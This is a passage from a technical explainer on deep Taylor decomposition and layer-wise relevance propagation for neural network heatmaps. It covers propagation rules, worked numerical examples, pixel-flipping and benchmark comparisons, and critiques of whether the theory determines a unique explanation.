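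Sixt and Landgraf object that $c$ cannot be constant for all inputs, since a different input can lead to a completely different output. They allow that treating $c$ as constant could be approximately right locally, if the root stays in the linear region of the input. For the z⁺-rule, staying in that region is not sufficient, because $c_1$ falls by half between (3, 1) and (3.25, 0.875) even though no neuron switches on or off.

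A network with two hidden neurons is an unfavorable test, because it has almost no other activations to dilute a change. But the dilution argument considers a change in only one activation, while the search for a root usually changes many inputs, and therefore many activations, at once. If all 50 inhibiting activations in the larger example rose by half, the fraction would drop from 0.5 to 0.25.

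Samek and colleagues extend the argument from the output down to the first layer by induction. Each step relies on an approximation in the layer above, and the argument does not limit how much the errors can grow across layers. If no bias is positive, the heatmap is still conservative and non-negative, because those properties follow from the propagation formula whether or not $c$ is constant. However, the heatmap is a Taylor decomposition of a simplified relevance function, and users have to check how closely that function matches the real one for each network.

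### The complete backward pass

The computation starts with an ordinary forward pass that stores all the activations. The output neuron for the chosen class then receives its score as relevance, usually the score before the softmax, the final step that turns scores into probabilities. From there, the tutorial's four steps for the z⁺-rule repeat at each layer. In symbols, they are

$$z_k = \sum_j x_j w_{jk}^+, \qquad s_k = \frac{R_k}{z_k}, \qquad c_j = \sum_k w_{jk}^+ s_k, \qquad R_j = x_j c_j$$

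The third step produces the same $c_j$ that the theory treats as constant. For the deeper example, the algorithm gives:

| Layer | $z$ | $s$ | $c$ | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output to hidden neurons | 4 | 0.5 | (0.5, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Hidden neurons to inputs | (5, 3) | (0.4, 0) | (0.4, 0.8) | (1.2, 0.8) |

The hidden layers all use the z⁺-rule, and only the bottom layer may need a different rule to fit the inputs. The zᴮ-rule takes three backward products, one each for the full weights, their positive parts and their negative parts. The $w^2$-rule uses squared, normalized weights, which can be computed once and reused for every image. For color images, the last step adds up the relevances of each pixel's three color channels.

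A programmer can implement the four steps with the functions neural network libraries provide for running and training a network. The tutorial's code copies a layer, replaces its negative weights with zeros, sets its biases to zero and calls the library's forward and backward functions. This also works for convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at many positions in an image.

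Each hidden layer requires two products with its weights and no search for a root. Samek and colleagues estimate that the total computation is on the order of one backward pass, and they report that implementations on graphics processors can compute hundreds of explanations per second.

### Pooling, biases and normalization

Practical networks also contain layers that are not plain ReLU layers. Sum-pooling and average-pooling are easy to include because they are linear layers with constant positive weights. Max-pooling passes on only the largest activation in a group, and there are two ways to handle it. Montavon and colleagues report that the original version of layer-wise relevance propagation gave all the relevance to the largest activation. They recommend dividing it in proportion to the activations instead:

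$$R_j = \frac{x_j}{\sum_{j'} x_{j'}}\, R_k$$

Suppose a group has activations of 4 and 3.9 and a relevance of 4. Winner-take-all gives (4, 0), and a tiny change in the image could reverse this to (0, 4). The proportional rule gives about (2.03, 1.97), which changes smoothly, but it assigns nearly half the relevance to the second neuron even though max-pooling discarded that neuron's value. The tutorial recommends building networks with sum-pooling or average-pooling to avoid the problem.

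In the 2015 paper, positive biases absorb some of the relevance, and these losses build up in a deep network. If the biases absorbed 5% of the relevance in each of ten layers, only about 60% would reach the pixels. The tutorial's code sets the biases to zero during the backward pass, so its heatmaps keep all the relevance but attribute the biases' contributions to pixels.

Normalization layers rescale activations, sometimes based on the activity of neighboring neurons. Montavon and colleagues bypassed these layers in the two large image classifiers they tested, passing the relevance through unchanged. The tutorial mentions a more elaborate rule by Binder and colleagues, based on a Taylor expansion of the normalization function, which makes the heatmaps somewhat more selective. Batch normalization is simpler because after training it only multiplies each value by a fixed number and adds another.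 Samek and colleagues recommend merging it into the neighboring linear layer before computing any relevance.

Long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, which process sequences such as sentences, multiply the values of paired neurons. One neuron in each pair is a gate with a value between 0 and 1, and the other carries the signal. Samek and colleagues assign all the relevance to the signal neuron and none to the gate. To justify this, they model the relevance as the product of the gate's value, the hyperbolic tangent of the signal neuron's total input, and a constant. At the nearest root, the signal neuron's total input is zero and the gate is unchanged, so the gate's term in the Taylor expansion is zero.

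The expansion is accurate only where the hyperbolic tangent is nearly linear. For a total of 0.2, its value is about 0.197, but for a total of 2 it is 0.964, less than half the first-order prediction. Still, in experiments on language data, this rule clearly outperformed two alternatives that also gave relevance to the gate.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Using other propagation rules in the same backward pass gives other versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Besides conservation, Bach and colleagues suggested an optional constraint that an input with a larger term in a neuron's total should not receive a smaller share of its relevance. The $w^2$-rule violates this constraint. In hidden neuron 1, the term is 3 for $x_1$ and 2 for $x_2$, but the rule gives $x_2$ four times as much relevance as $x_1$.

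The simplest LRP rule, now usually called LRP-0, is the same as the z-rule, except that many versions include the bias in the denominator. Its shares can become very large when positive and negative terms nearly cancel. For example, a neuron with terms of 2.01 and −2 and a relevance of 1 would pass on 201 and −200.

The ε-rule limits this by adding a small number to the denominator. For a neuron with a positive total and no bias, it is

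$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\varepsilon + \sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

The added number, which is unrelated to the Taylor error $\varepsilon$, absorbs some relevance, and a very large value absorbs nearly all of it.

Bach and colleagues also proposed the αβ-rule, which treats positive and negative terms separately. In the notation of later papers, with superscripts for the positive and negative parts, it reads

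$$R_i = \sum_j \left( \alpha\, \frac{(x_i w_{ij})^+}{\sum_{i'} (x_{i'} w_{i'j})^+} - \beta\, \frac{(x_i w_{ij})^-}{\sum_{i'} (x_{i'} w_{i'j})^-} \right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1$$

The 2015 LRP paper instead has a plus sign before β and requires α + β = 1, so the popular setting α = 2, β = 1 is written α = 2, β = −1 in that paper's notation.

The γ-rule came later, in the overview chapter *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2019). It keeps the negative terms but gives extra weight to the positive ones:

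$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i (w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} (w_{i'j} + \gamma w_{i'j}^+)}\, R_j$$

Hidden neuron 2, which computes 3 − 2 = 1 and has no bias, shows how the rules differ. With a relevance of 1, it passes on:

| Rule | To $x_1$ | To $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| ε-rule, ε = 0.25 | 2.4 | −1.6 | 0.8 |
| αβ-rule, α = 2, β = 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| γ-rule, γ = 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
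| αβ-rule, α = 1, β = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

### Which rules does the theory recover?

The last row shows the clearest match. With α = 1, β = 0 and non-negative activations, the αβ-rule is the z⁺-rule. Samek and colleagues note that excitation backprop, an explanation method developed separately, also uses this rule. Montavon and colleagues present the match between the αβ-rule and the z⁺-rule as a main result of the 2015 paper, because it provides a derivation for a setting that LRP users had previously chosen by trial and error.

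The ε-rule was originally a numerical fix, but Samek and colleagues describe a Taylor expansion that produces it. The expansion point is a scaled-down copy of the neuron's input. For neuron 2 and ε = 0.25, the scale is 0.25/(1 + 0.25) = 0.2 and the point is (0.6, 0.2). The neuron's value there is 0.2, so the point is not a root. This value is the zero-order term of the expansion, and it equals the relevance that the rule absorbs.

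The γ-rule corresponds to a root, which for neuron 2 and γ = 1 is (1.5, 0.75). As γ grows, this root approaches (2, 1), the root used by the z⁺-rule. Samek and colleagues state that the points for LRP-0, the ε-rule and the γ-rule have only positive components, which makes them suitable for layers that receive ReLU activations. Sixt and Landgraf object that the root of the γ-rule can have negative components. Which description holds depends on the bias. If the bias is zero or negative, no component of the root is negative, but a large enough positive bias can make components negative.

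Samek and colleagues list no derivation from deep Taylor decomposition for other settings of the αβ-rule, such as α = 2, β = 1. For neuron 2, the shares 2 and −1 correspond to a root at (1, 0.5). But for a neuron with weights (1, −1) and the same input, the rule gives 4 and −2, and the matching root is (−1, −1), which no ReLU layer can produce. The setting also does not conserve relevance when a neuron has no negative terms. In the original example, neuron 1 has a relevance of 4, but its inputs would receive 4.8 and 3.2, or 8 in total.

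The case for this setting is mostly practical. Samek and colleagues describe its heatmaps as sharp and value being able to see evidence against a class. In the tutorial's interpretation, excitatory inputs share the relevance and inhibitory inputs share a "counter-relevance".

If the denominator includes the bias, LRP-0 satisfies the constancy assumption exactly within a linear region, because the neuron's activation cancels and $c$ is constant. In the deeper example, $c$ is (1, −2), the gradient of the output with respect to the hidden activations. The inputs then receive (−3, 6), and the bias of neuron 1 receives −1. This is gradient × input, with the noise that the layered method was supposed to remove. One value of $c$ is also negative, contrary to the assumption of the training-free model. The z⁺-rule avoids negative relevance in this example, but its approximation is less accurate.

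Samek and colleagues advise using LRP-0 only for simple functions, such as the very top layers of an image classifier. They recommend the ε-rule for fully connected layers near the output, and the γ-rule or αβ-rule for the convolutional layers below. For an unfamiliar ReLU network, they default to α = 1, β = 0 in every hidden layer, partly because this setting has no parameters to tune.

### Sharper heatmaps that need tuning

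In the supplement to the 2015 paper, Montavon and colleagues compared deep Taylor decomposition with LRP on the digit networks and on two large image classifiers, CaffeNet and GoogleNet. The deep Taylor heatmaps looked similar in all cases. LRP also produced good heatmaps, but the best parameters differed between networks. The setting α = 2, β = 1 worked well for CaffeNet, tended to give overly sparse heatmaps for GoogleNet, and produced a lot of negative relevance on the digits. Some settings assigned relevance to the distractor digit, which the network was supposed to ignore.

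LRP was better in other respects. Its heatmaps were sharper, tended to assign very little relevance to irrelevant parts of the image, and suffered less from an artifact caused by the stride, the number of pixels by which a convolutional layer moves its weights between positions. The later tutorial suggests reducing such artifacts by averaging the heatmaps of slightly shifted copies of the image. Montavon and colleagues acknowledged LRP's "superiority" on these points and left explaining it to future work. Their comparison relied largely on looking at heatmaps, so it does not establish which method describes the networks more accurately. It does suggest that deriving a rule from a Taylor expansion made the results more stable across networks.

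## How do its heatmaps compare with those of sensitivity analysis?

Montavon and colleagues compared the two methods on images of handwritten digits and on photographs. They measured some properties of the digit heatmaps but judged the photograph heatmaps only by eye. Later tests altered the images and measured how the network's output or the heatmap changed.

### Pairs of handwritten digits

The digit images measure 28 × 56 pixels and show two digits from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Montavon and colleagues trained a network to output 100 if the image contains a target, a digit from 0 to 3, and 0 if it does not. A distractor, a digit from 4 to 9, appears next to the target. The network has one layer of 400 hidden neurons, and training minimized the squared difference between its output and the correct value. Because the correct value is 100 whenever a target is present,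 each image with a target has roughly the same amount of relevance to divide among its pixels.

A good heatmap should mark the target and not the distractor. On visual inspection, every method, including sensitivity analysis, put most of the relevance on the target. But the sensitivity heatmaps were incomplete and uneven in strength, and they had considerable scores at the border of the image, where there is no information. The $w^2$-rule gave blurred heatmaps that did not quite line up with the digit. The $z^B$-rule's heatmaps were blurred too, but they covered the whole digit and lined up with it.

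The scores at the border are not necessarily errors. If a pixel is black in nearly every training image, its weight acts like an addition to the neuron's bias. Training therefore shifts a neuron's weights on all such pixels by about the same amount, which preserves their random initial differences. Turning one of these pixels white would probably change the output, so the derivative with respect to that pixel is correctly nonzero. But since the data hardly ever contain such a change, the derivative does little to explain why a particular image scored 100.

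A second network had two layers of 400 detection neurons. It summed the first layer's activations in groups of four and passed the 100 sums to the second layer. Sensitivity analysis and nearest-root Taylor decomposition now gave noisy and incomplete heatmaps, while the deep Taylor heatmaps looked much like those for the shallow network. This fits the argument that gradients become noisier with depth, although the heatmaps were again compared by eye.

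For both networks, Montavon and colleagues also plotted the sum of each image's relevances against the output and counted how often relevances of each size and sign occurred:

| Network | Method | Do the relevances sum to the output? | Negative relevances |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | Nearest-root Taylor | No, a large part is missing | Few |
| One layer | Deep Taylor, $w^2$-rule or zᴮ-rule | Yes | None |
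| Two layers | Nearest-root Taylor | No | None |
| Two layers | Deep Taylor, min-max model | Nearly | None |
| Two layers | Deep Taylor, training-free model | Yes | None |

The plots include sensitivity analysis, although its scores are not meant to add up to the output. The counts also show that the zᴮ-rule spreads relevance over more pixels than the nearest-root methods and produces fewer extreme values.

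### Checks that a method passes by construction

The $w^2$-rule and the zᴮ-rule are conservative and positive whatever the weights, so most of the deep Taylor results in this table were guaranteed. A network with random weights would also pass. For these rules, the plots confirm that the code is correct, but they are not evidence that the heatmaps show what the network uses.

Sarpong and Commey make the general point that a property such as completeness is a theorem about a method, so it isn't something to test on a dataset. The empirical findings in the table are the large loss for nearest-root Taylor decomposition and the small loss for the min-max model, because neither follows from a formula.

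Sensitivity analysis could also satisfy conservation and positivity if one rescaled its scores to add up to the output. Rescaling would change only the heatmap's overall brightness, so the gaps in the digit and the scores at the border would remain. Satisfying these two properties therefore doesn't show that deep Taylor decomposition is better than sensitivity analysis.

They also cannot show whether a heatmap depends on the class it is meant to explain. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) argues that in deep convolutional networks, the pattern of an LRP heatmap depends on which ReLU neurons are active and which inputs the pooling layers select, not on the class. If so, the heatmaps for "cat" and "dog" could each sum to the right score while marking the same pixels. The argument applies to plain gradients too, so it gives no reason to prefer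 sensitivity analysis. More informative tests randomize the network's weights or use artificial images where the relevant objects are known.

### Photographs

For the photographs, Montavon and colleagues used CaffeNet and GoogleNet, which recognize the object classes of the ImageNet competition. The images came from Pixabay and Wikimedia Commons. They compared sensitivity analysis with the training-free version of deep Taylor decomposition because a root search would have been too slow.

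The paper shows heatmaps for eight images of different classes. Sensitivity analysis gave most of the relevance to a few pixels, whereas the deep Taylor heatmaps covered the whole object. The areas they marked included a shark's dorsal fin, a cat's head, the flame above some matchsticks and the wheels of a motorbike. In an image with two frogs, the deep Taylor heatmap marked both. Deep Taylor decomposition mostly left out distracting structures, such as the horizontal lines above the cat. It did less well on overlapping sheep against a background of the same color and on a scooter in a busy street, where much of the relevance went to the background.

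In a ninth image, of a volcano, relevance appeared on both sides of the mountain's outline. Montavon and colleagues consider this reasonable because detecting an edge requires the pixels on both sides of it.

The heatmaps for the two networks were similar, but those for GoogleNet had more relevance on the objects. Montavon and colleagues attribute this to GoogleNet's higher accuracy. That is plausible, but the images alone cannot confirm it, because relevance on the background may mean that the network used the background or that the method misplaced the relevance. The same ambiguity applies to the sheep and the scooter. A heatmap that covers the whole object is not necessarily more accurate than one that marks a few pixels, because a network may recognize an object from a small part of it.

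### Nearly identical inputs

The 2017 tutorial proposes a test that does not rely on a viewer's judgment. If two inputs are almost the same and the network's output is continuous, their explanations should be almost the same too. Montavon and colleagues measure violations by the largest change in the heatmap relative to the change in the input:

$$\max_{x \neq x'} \frac{\|R(x) - R(x')\|_1}{\|x - x'\|_2}$$

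The numerator adds up the absolute changes in all the relevances, and the denominator is the ordinary distance between the inputs.

Their example is the function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ for non-negative inputs. A ReLU network can compute it with three hidden neurons, each with a weight of 0.5 to the output:

$$h_1 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, x_2 - x_1), \qquad h_3 = \max(0, x_1 + x_2)$$

At (1.01, 1), the hidden activations are 0.01, 0 and 2.01, and the output is 1.01. With the z⁺-rule in both layers, the calculation is:

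1. The output neuron gives the hidden neurons relevances of 0.005, 0 and 1.005.
2. The first hidden neuron has a positive weight only on $x_1$, so all of its 0.005 goes there.
3. The third hidden neuron divides its 1.005 in the ratio 1.01 to 1, which gives 0.505 to $x_1$ and 0.5 to $x_2$.
4. The heatmap is (0.51, 0.50).

At (1, 1.01), the two inputs have swapped roles, so the heatmap is (0.50, 0.51). The distance between the two points is about 0.014.

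| Method | At (1.01, 1) | At (1, 1.01) | Change relative to distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 141 |
| Gradient × input | (1.01, 0) | (0, 1.01) | 143 |
| Deep Taylor, z⁺-rule | (0.51, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.51) | 1.4 |

As two points on opposite sides of the line $x_1 = x_2$ get closer together, the first two ratios grow without limit, because the jump in the heatmap does not shrink. For the z⁺-rule, the ratio is at most $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.4) for any pair of non-negative inputs to this network.

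Montavon and colleagues also moved a handwritten "2" from left to right across the input of a convolutional network and added up the relevance in each quarter of the image. The network's output varied relatively little, but the explanations from sensitivity analysis and gradient × input fluctuated strongly. Only the deep Taylor explanations changed reasonably smoothly.

The jump in the sensitivity scores correctly describes the effect of small changes. At (1.01, 1), raising $x_2$ by 0.005 has no effect on the maximum. The jump is a defect only if the scores are supposed to explain the value 1.01, since both inputs are almost equally close to it. Scores can also be continuous without explaining anything. For example, dividing the output evenly would give (0.505, 0.505) at both points.

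### Pixel-flipping

A more direct test is to remove the parts of the image that a heatmap marks as relevant and see how far the output falls. This test, called pixel-flipping, originated with Bach and colleagues' work on LRP. The tutorial describes it as a loop:

1. Record the network's output.
2. Remove the remaining pixel or patch with the highest relevance.
3. Repeat until nothing is left, then plot the recorded outputs and calculate the area under the curve.

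A small area means the output fell early, so the heatmap ranked influential pixels first. For text, one can remove a word by setting the numbers that represent it to zero.

Montavon and colleagues applied this to the network from the moving-digit experiment, setting 4 × 4 pixel patches to black. In the case they plotted, deep Taylor decomposition was more selective than both sensitivity analysis and gradient × input.

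Using black to replace removed patches probably affected the comparison. Most of an MNIST image is already black, so blacking out a background patch changes nothing. Sensitivity analysis can give such patches high scores, because turning them white might change the output a lot, and each of them then uses up a step of the test without changing the image. The test therefore measures the effect of erasing parts of the digit, which is close to what deep Taylor decomposition is meant to measure. A poor result for sensitivity analysis on this test isn't a reason to avoid using derivatives to study small changes.

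There is also no neutral way to remove part of a photograph. A black square is unlike anything in the training data, so the network may respond to the square itself. Montavon and colleagues recommend keeping the altered image as close as possible to realistic data.

More recent tests vary the procedure to address this. *MambaLIFT* (2026), which proposes an attribution method for the VMamba family of image models, replaces pixels with a mean color in its main test and repeats the test with a blurred version of the image. It also removes pixels in two orders, most relevant first and least relevant first. A good ranking should produce a large difference between the two resulting curves.

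### Removing inputs from the example network

In the original example network at (3, 1), setting $x_2$ to zero leaves the output at 5, while setting $x_1$ to zero lowers it to 1. The sensitivity scores of (4, 0) are consistent with this. The $w^2$-rule gives (1, 4), so pixel-flipping would remove $x_2$ first and record outputs of 5, 5 and 0, instead of the 5, 1 and 0 it would record using the sensitivity scores.

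The z⁺-rule gives (3.4, 1.6) and passes the pixel-flipping test, which depends only on the order of the relevances. Judging their sizes requires a numerical standard. One candidate is the Shapley value from game theory, which is the average change in the output when an input switches from a reference value to its actual value, taken over all the orders in which the inputs can switch. With zero as the reference, the two orders give changes of (5, 0) and (4, 1), so the Shapley values are (4.5, 0.5). The rescaled sensitivity scores, (5, 0), are closer to these values than the z⁺-rule's relevances are.

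Sensitivity analysis does well here because both hidden neurons stay active as $x_2$ falls from 1 to 0. The derivative therefore stays the same and predicts the effect of removal exactly. Other inputs to the same network give different results:

| Input | Output | Output with $x_1 = 0$ | Output with $x_2 = 0$ | Sensitivity | z⁺-rule | $w^2$-rule | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
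| (3, 1) | 5 | 1 | 5 | (4, 0) | (3.4, 1.6) | (1, 4) | (4.5, 0.5) |
| (0.6, 0.1) | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | (1, 4) | (0.4, 0) | (0.08, 0.32) | (0.5, −0.1) |
| (3, 2) | 6 | 3 | 5 | (1, 4) | (2.6, 3.4) | (1.2, 4.8) | (4, 2) |

At (0.6, 0.1), only hidden neuron 2 is active, and $x_2$ lowers its activation. Sensitivity analysis squares the derivative, which removes its sign, so it gives $x_2$ the highest score even though removing $x_2$ raises the output. The z⁺-rule correctly ranks $x_1$ first.

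At (3, 2), all three methods rank $x_2$ first, although removing $x_1$ changes the output more. Removing $x_2$ lowers neuron 1 from 6 to 2 but raises neuron 2, which was off, to 3, so the output falls by only 1. None of the three methods accounts for neurons that are off at the given input.

For the network that computes $\max(x_1, x_2)$, the z⁺-rule matches the Shapley values exactly. At (1.01, 1), adding $x_1$ first gives contributions of (1.01, 0), and adding $x_2$ first gives (0.01, 1). Their average is (0.51, 0.50), the same as the deep Taylor heatmap. Whether deep Taylor decomposition or sensitivity analysis agrees better with the effects of removing inputs depends on the network and the input, so small examples can favor either method.

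The Shapley values depend on how removing an input is defined, so they are not a neutral standard either. Suppose the reference value of $x_2$ is 2 instead of 0. Switching $x_2$ from 1 to its reference value now raises the output from 5 to 6, and the Shapley values become (3.5, −1.5). They sum to 2, the difference between the output of 5 and the output of 3 at the reference point (0, 2). Sarpong and Commey describe two other ways to define a missing input, which are to average over a range of reference values or to condition on the inputs that remain. These two generally give different Shapley values unless the inputs are statistically independent.

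### Opposite effects that cannot cancel

The first row of the table also shows a drawback of requiring every share to be non-negative. The effects of $x_2$ on the two hidden neurons cancel in the output, but its shares of their relevance can't cancel. Under the z⁺-rule, $x_2$ keeps the 1.6 it receives from neuron 1, because a negative share from neuron 2 would be needed to offset it. Under the $w^2$-rule, both shares are positive and add up to 4.

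If the inputs cannot be negative, no other non-negative rule would solve this. Neuron 1 switches off only if $x_1 + 2x_2$ falls to 1, so $x_2$ must be 0.5 or lower at the root point. Any permitted root therefore gives $x_2$ at least 1 unit of neuron 1's relevance. The heatmap (5, 0) satisfies the definition of consistency, but the layered method cannot produce it under these conditions.

A signed rule lets positive and negative shares cancel. The z-rule gives $x_2$ shares of 1.6 and −2, which total −0.4. This is still not zero, but it at least suggests that the input does not support the score. In the z⁺ heatmap, 1.6 could mean either that an input supports the output or that it has opposing effects that cancel.

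In image classifiers, most pixels feed many neurons, often through both positive and negative weights. Some of the relevance that makes a deep Taylor heatmap look complete could therefore come from effects that cancel each other out in the network. One would have to remove the pixels to find out how much.

### Benchmarks on larger networks

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) benchmarks gradients and LRP rules on 565 ImageNet photographs from 50 classes, each with a pixel mask showing where the object is. The gradient method scores each pixel by the largest absolute derivative across its color channels. Squaring these scores would not change the ranking of the pixels, so the method's pixel-flipping results also hold for the largest squared derivative.

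The benchmark does not test the z⁺-rule in all hidden layers. The closest match to deep Taylor decomposition is a mixture that applies the zᴮ-rule to the pixels, the γ-rule to the convolutional layers and the ε-rule to the fully connected layers. The γ-rule approaches the z⁺-rule as γ grows. The table also includes the ε-rule by itself and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of 50 noisy copies of the image. VGG-16 and ResNet-50 are two widely used convolutional networks.

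| Network | Method | Pixel-flipping area (lower is better) | Share on the object (higher is better) | Change under noise (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Gradient | 10.96 | 0.522 | 1.212 |
| VGG-16 | SmoothGrad | 9.24 | 0.533 | 0.641 |
| VGG-16 | ε-rule | 8.61 | 0.613 | 1.173 |
| VGG-16 | γ-rule mixture | 10.07 | 0.601 | 0.515 |
| ResNet-50 | Gradient | 5.91 | 0.481 | 1.448 |
| ResNet-50 | SmoothGrad | 5.17 | 0.549 | 0.735 |
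| ResNet-50 | ε-rule | 5.14 | 0.603 | 1.246 |
| ResNet-50 | γ-rule mixture | 4.53 | 0.711 | 0.633 |

The pixel-flipping area covers the first 20% of removals, and a mean replaces each removed value. The last column gives the largest relative change in the heatmap across 50 slightly noisy copies of an image, measured on 200 of the photographs.

On ResNet-50, the γ-rule mixture is clearly better than the gradient in all three columns. On VGG-16, its advantage in pixel-flipping is small, and over the first 5% of removals it scores slightly worse (14.83 against 14.47, with overlapping confidence intervals). The most relevant pixel lies on the object in 69% of images for the mixture and 74% for the gradient.

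The change under noise is the closest counterpart to the tutorial's continuity test, and by this measure the mixture is far more stable than the gradient on both networks. The ε-rule is about as unstable as the gradient on VGG-16 and only somewhat more stable on ResNet-50. This is expected, because with a small ε the rule is close to gradient × input. Passing relevance back layer by layer is therefore not enough to ensure stability, which depends on the propagation rule.

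SmoothGrad, which averages gradients, beats the mixture at pixel-flipping on VGG-16, so at least part of the plain gradient's poor result seems to come from noise that averaging can remove. The comparison also favors the LRP rules somewhat, because their settings were chosen on 50 validation images. For the γ-rule, 30 settings were tried per network, whereas the plain gradient has none to tune.

A large share on the object doesn't prove that a heatmap follows the network's reasoning. Grad-CAM, a method that builds a coarse heatmap from the last convolutional layer, has a share of 0.664 on ResNet-50, well above the gradient's 0.481. But its pixel-flipping area is 6.15, worse than the gradient's 5.91. A method can apparently find the object without identifying the pixels that most affect the score.

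*Feature salience* (2026) raises a related concern about images with watermarks and images of different lightness. It tests integrated gradients, a related method (Gradient SHAP), an older visualization method (deconvolution) and two LRP rules (the ε-rule and the αβ-rule), along with two baselines that do not use the model. It concludes that the explanations depend on how much a feature stands out in the image and not on how informative it is for the task. Because the tests include LRP, the concern extends to methods that pass relevance back through the layers.

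## Does the theory determine which explanation is right?

Several propagation rules follow from a Taylor expansion, and they give different heatmaps for the same prediction. Some researchers have nevertheless treated the theory as a guarantee of quality. Sixt and Landgraf quote a 2022 overview by Andreas Holzinger and colleagues, who credited layer-wise relevance propagation with a "theoretical underpinning making it a trustworthy and robust explanation method". Sixt and Landgraf conclude from four propositions and a numerical test that deep Taylor decomposition can justify virtually any explanation.

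### One neuron, many roots

Hidden neuron 1 of the example network is enough to show the freedom. It has weights (1, 2), a bias of −1 and an activation of 4 at the input (3, 1). Suppose someone wants to give $s$ of its relevance to $x_1$ and the remaining $4 - s$ to $x_2$. The point to expand at is

$$\tilde{x} = \Big(3 - s,\ \frac{s}{2} - 1\Big)$$

At this point the neuron's total is $(3 - s) + (s - 2) - 1 = 0$, so the point is a root for every $s$. The Taylor terms are $1 \cdot s = s$ and $2 \cdot (2 - s/2) = 4 - s$, as desired.

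| Relevances from neuron 1 | Root point | How one might arrive at it |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 4) | (3, −1) | Change only $x_2$ |
| (0.8, 3.2) | (2.2, −0.6) | $w^2$-rule |
| (2, 2) | (1, 0) | Nearest root with non-negative inputs |
| (2.4, 1.6) | (0.6, 0.2) | z⁺-rule |
| (3, 1) | (0, 0.5) | Set $x_1$ to zero, then lower $x_2$ |
| (10, −6) | (−7, 4) | Arbitrary choice |

Montavon and colleagues describe the root point as the one free variable of Taylor decomposition, and they use the input domain to restrict it. If inputs cannot be negative, both coordinates of the root must be at least zero, so $s$ has to lie between 2 and 3. That excludes the $w^2$-rule and the arbitrary choice. The z⁺-rule gives $s = 2.4$, but the domain restriction provides no reason to prefer 2.4 to 2.1 or 2.9.

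The width of this range equals the size of the bias. If the bias were zero, the origin would be the only permitted root of neuron 1, and the relevances would have to be (3, 2). The domain therefore determines the relevances uniquely for a neuron with positive weights, non-negative inputs and no bias.

Inhibitory inputs make the explanation less determined again, sometimes drastically. Take a neuron with 100 terms of +1 and 50 terms of −1, which has an activation of 50. Setting any 50 of the excitatory inputs to zero brings the activation to zero. Those 50 inputs then receive a relevance of 1 each, and all the others receive none. Choosing the other 50 excitatory inputs instead gives a heatmap that doesn't overlap with the first.

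In the example network, non-negative inputs and non-negative relevances allow every heatmap from (2, 3) to (4, 1). So the theory does not determine which of the two inputs is more relevant. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that there is no principled way to pick the roots and rules.

### Staying in the linear region

Their propositions concern the recursion through several layers. They call every expansion point a root point, whether or not the function is zero there. According to the first proposition, the admissible region for a layer's relevances is never larger than the linear region of the network above that layer's input. Working layer by layer therefore does not relax the requirement to expand inside the input's linear region, even though each step deals with a simpler function.

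The proof is by induction from the output downwards. At the output, the relevance is the score itself, so the two regions coincide. One layer down, the expansion point has to stay where both that layer and the relevance above it are linear. Each additional layer can add conditions but never removes any. If a deep network has tiny linear regions, the expansion points must therefore stay close to the input, which was one of the reasons for abandoning the single expansion.

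This seems right for the relevances of a layer taken together, but a single neuron can allow a wider choice of root points. In the original example network, the relevance of neuron 2 is $x_1 - 2x_2$ wherever that is positive, regardless of neuron 1. The z-rule expands it at the origin, which is outside the network's linear region because neuron 1 is off there, yet the shares of 3 and −2 still add up to 1. Sixt and Landgraf in effect accept this for one hidden layer, where they call every point on the neuron's active side valid.

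The condition matters in the deeper example, where the output is $\max(0,\ h_1 - 2h_2) = 2$. The training-free model places the root of neuron 1 at (0.6, 0.2). On the line from (3, 1) to this root, the output neuron switches off at (1, 0.33), and the true relevance of neuron 1 is zero from that point on. An expansion of the true relevance at (0.6, 0.2) would therefore have a gradient of zero and attribute nothing to the inputs.

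### Fixed expansion points lead back to the gradient

Suppose that the expansion points do not move when the input changes slightly. The relevance of hidden neuron $k$ is then a slope times the distance of its activation from a constant. If the activation rises by 0.1, the relevance rises by 0.1 times the slope, which is also what the output does. Differentiating the relevances layer by layer therefore reproduces the chain rule, and at the bottom the slopes are those of the whole network. This is the idea behind the second proposition, which gives the input relevances as

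$$R_i(x) = R_i(\tilde{x}) + \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,(x_i - \tilde{x}_i)$$

If the expansion point is the origin and the relevance there is zero, what remains is gradient × input.

In the deeper example, if the hidden expansion point stays fixed at (2, 1), the relevances of the two hidden neurons near this input are $h_1 - 2$ and $-2(h_2 - 1)$. At the input itself, they equal 2 and 0. Their gradients with respect to the inputs are (1, 2) and (−2, 4), which add up to (−1, 6), the gradient of the output. The second neuron's gradient contributes to this sum even though its relevance is 0 at the input.

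The best-known case is LRP-0, which uses zero as the expansion point in every layer. Sixt and Landgraf credit Avanti Shrikumar and colleagues with first noting in 2016 that LRP-0 is equivalent to gradient × input for ReLU networks. Sarpong and Commey list a corresponding link for the ε-rule on ReLU networks without biases. The new proposition extends the result from zero to any locally constant expansion point.

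Such points are also a natural choice. One could search for a suitable point once in each linear region and reuse it for every input there, or take the point in the region with the lowest output. The theory allows the point to jump at the boundary between regions. Sixt and Landgraf think this contradicts the method's purpose, which was to find something more stable than the gradient.

The formula uses a single point $\tilde{x}$ for all the neurons of the first hidden layer, while deep Taylor decomposition allows each neuron its own. Suppose the z⁺ roots in the original example network are fixed at (0.6, 0.2) for neuron 1 and (2, 1) for neuron 2, both on the edge of the input's linear region. The heatmap is still (3.4, 1.6), although the network's gradient is (2, 0) and the formula would give $x_2$ only its relevance at the expansion point. Fixed points guarantee that each neuron uses its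 true slope, but the slopes combine into the network's gradient only if the neurons also share an expansion point.

### Moving expansion points

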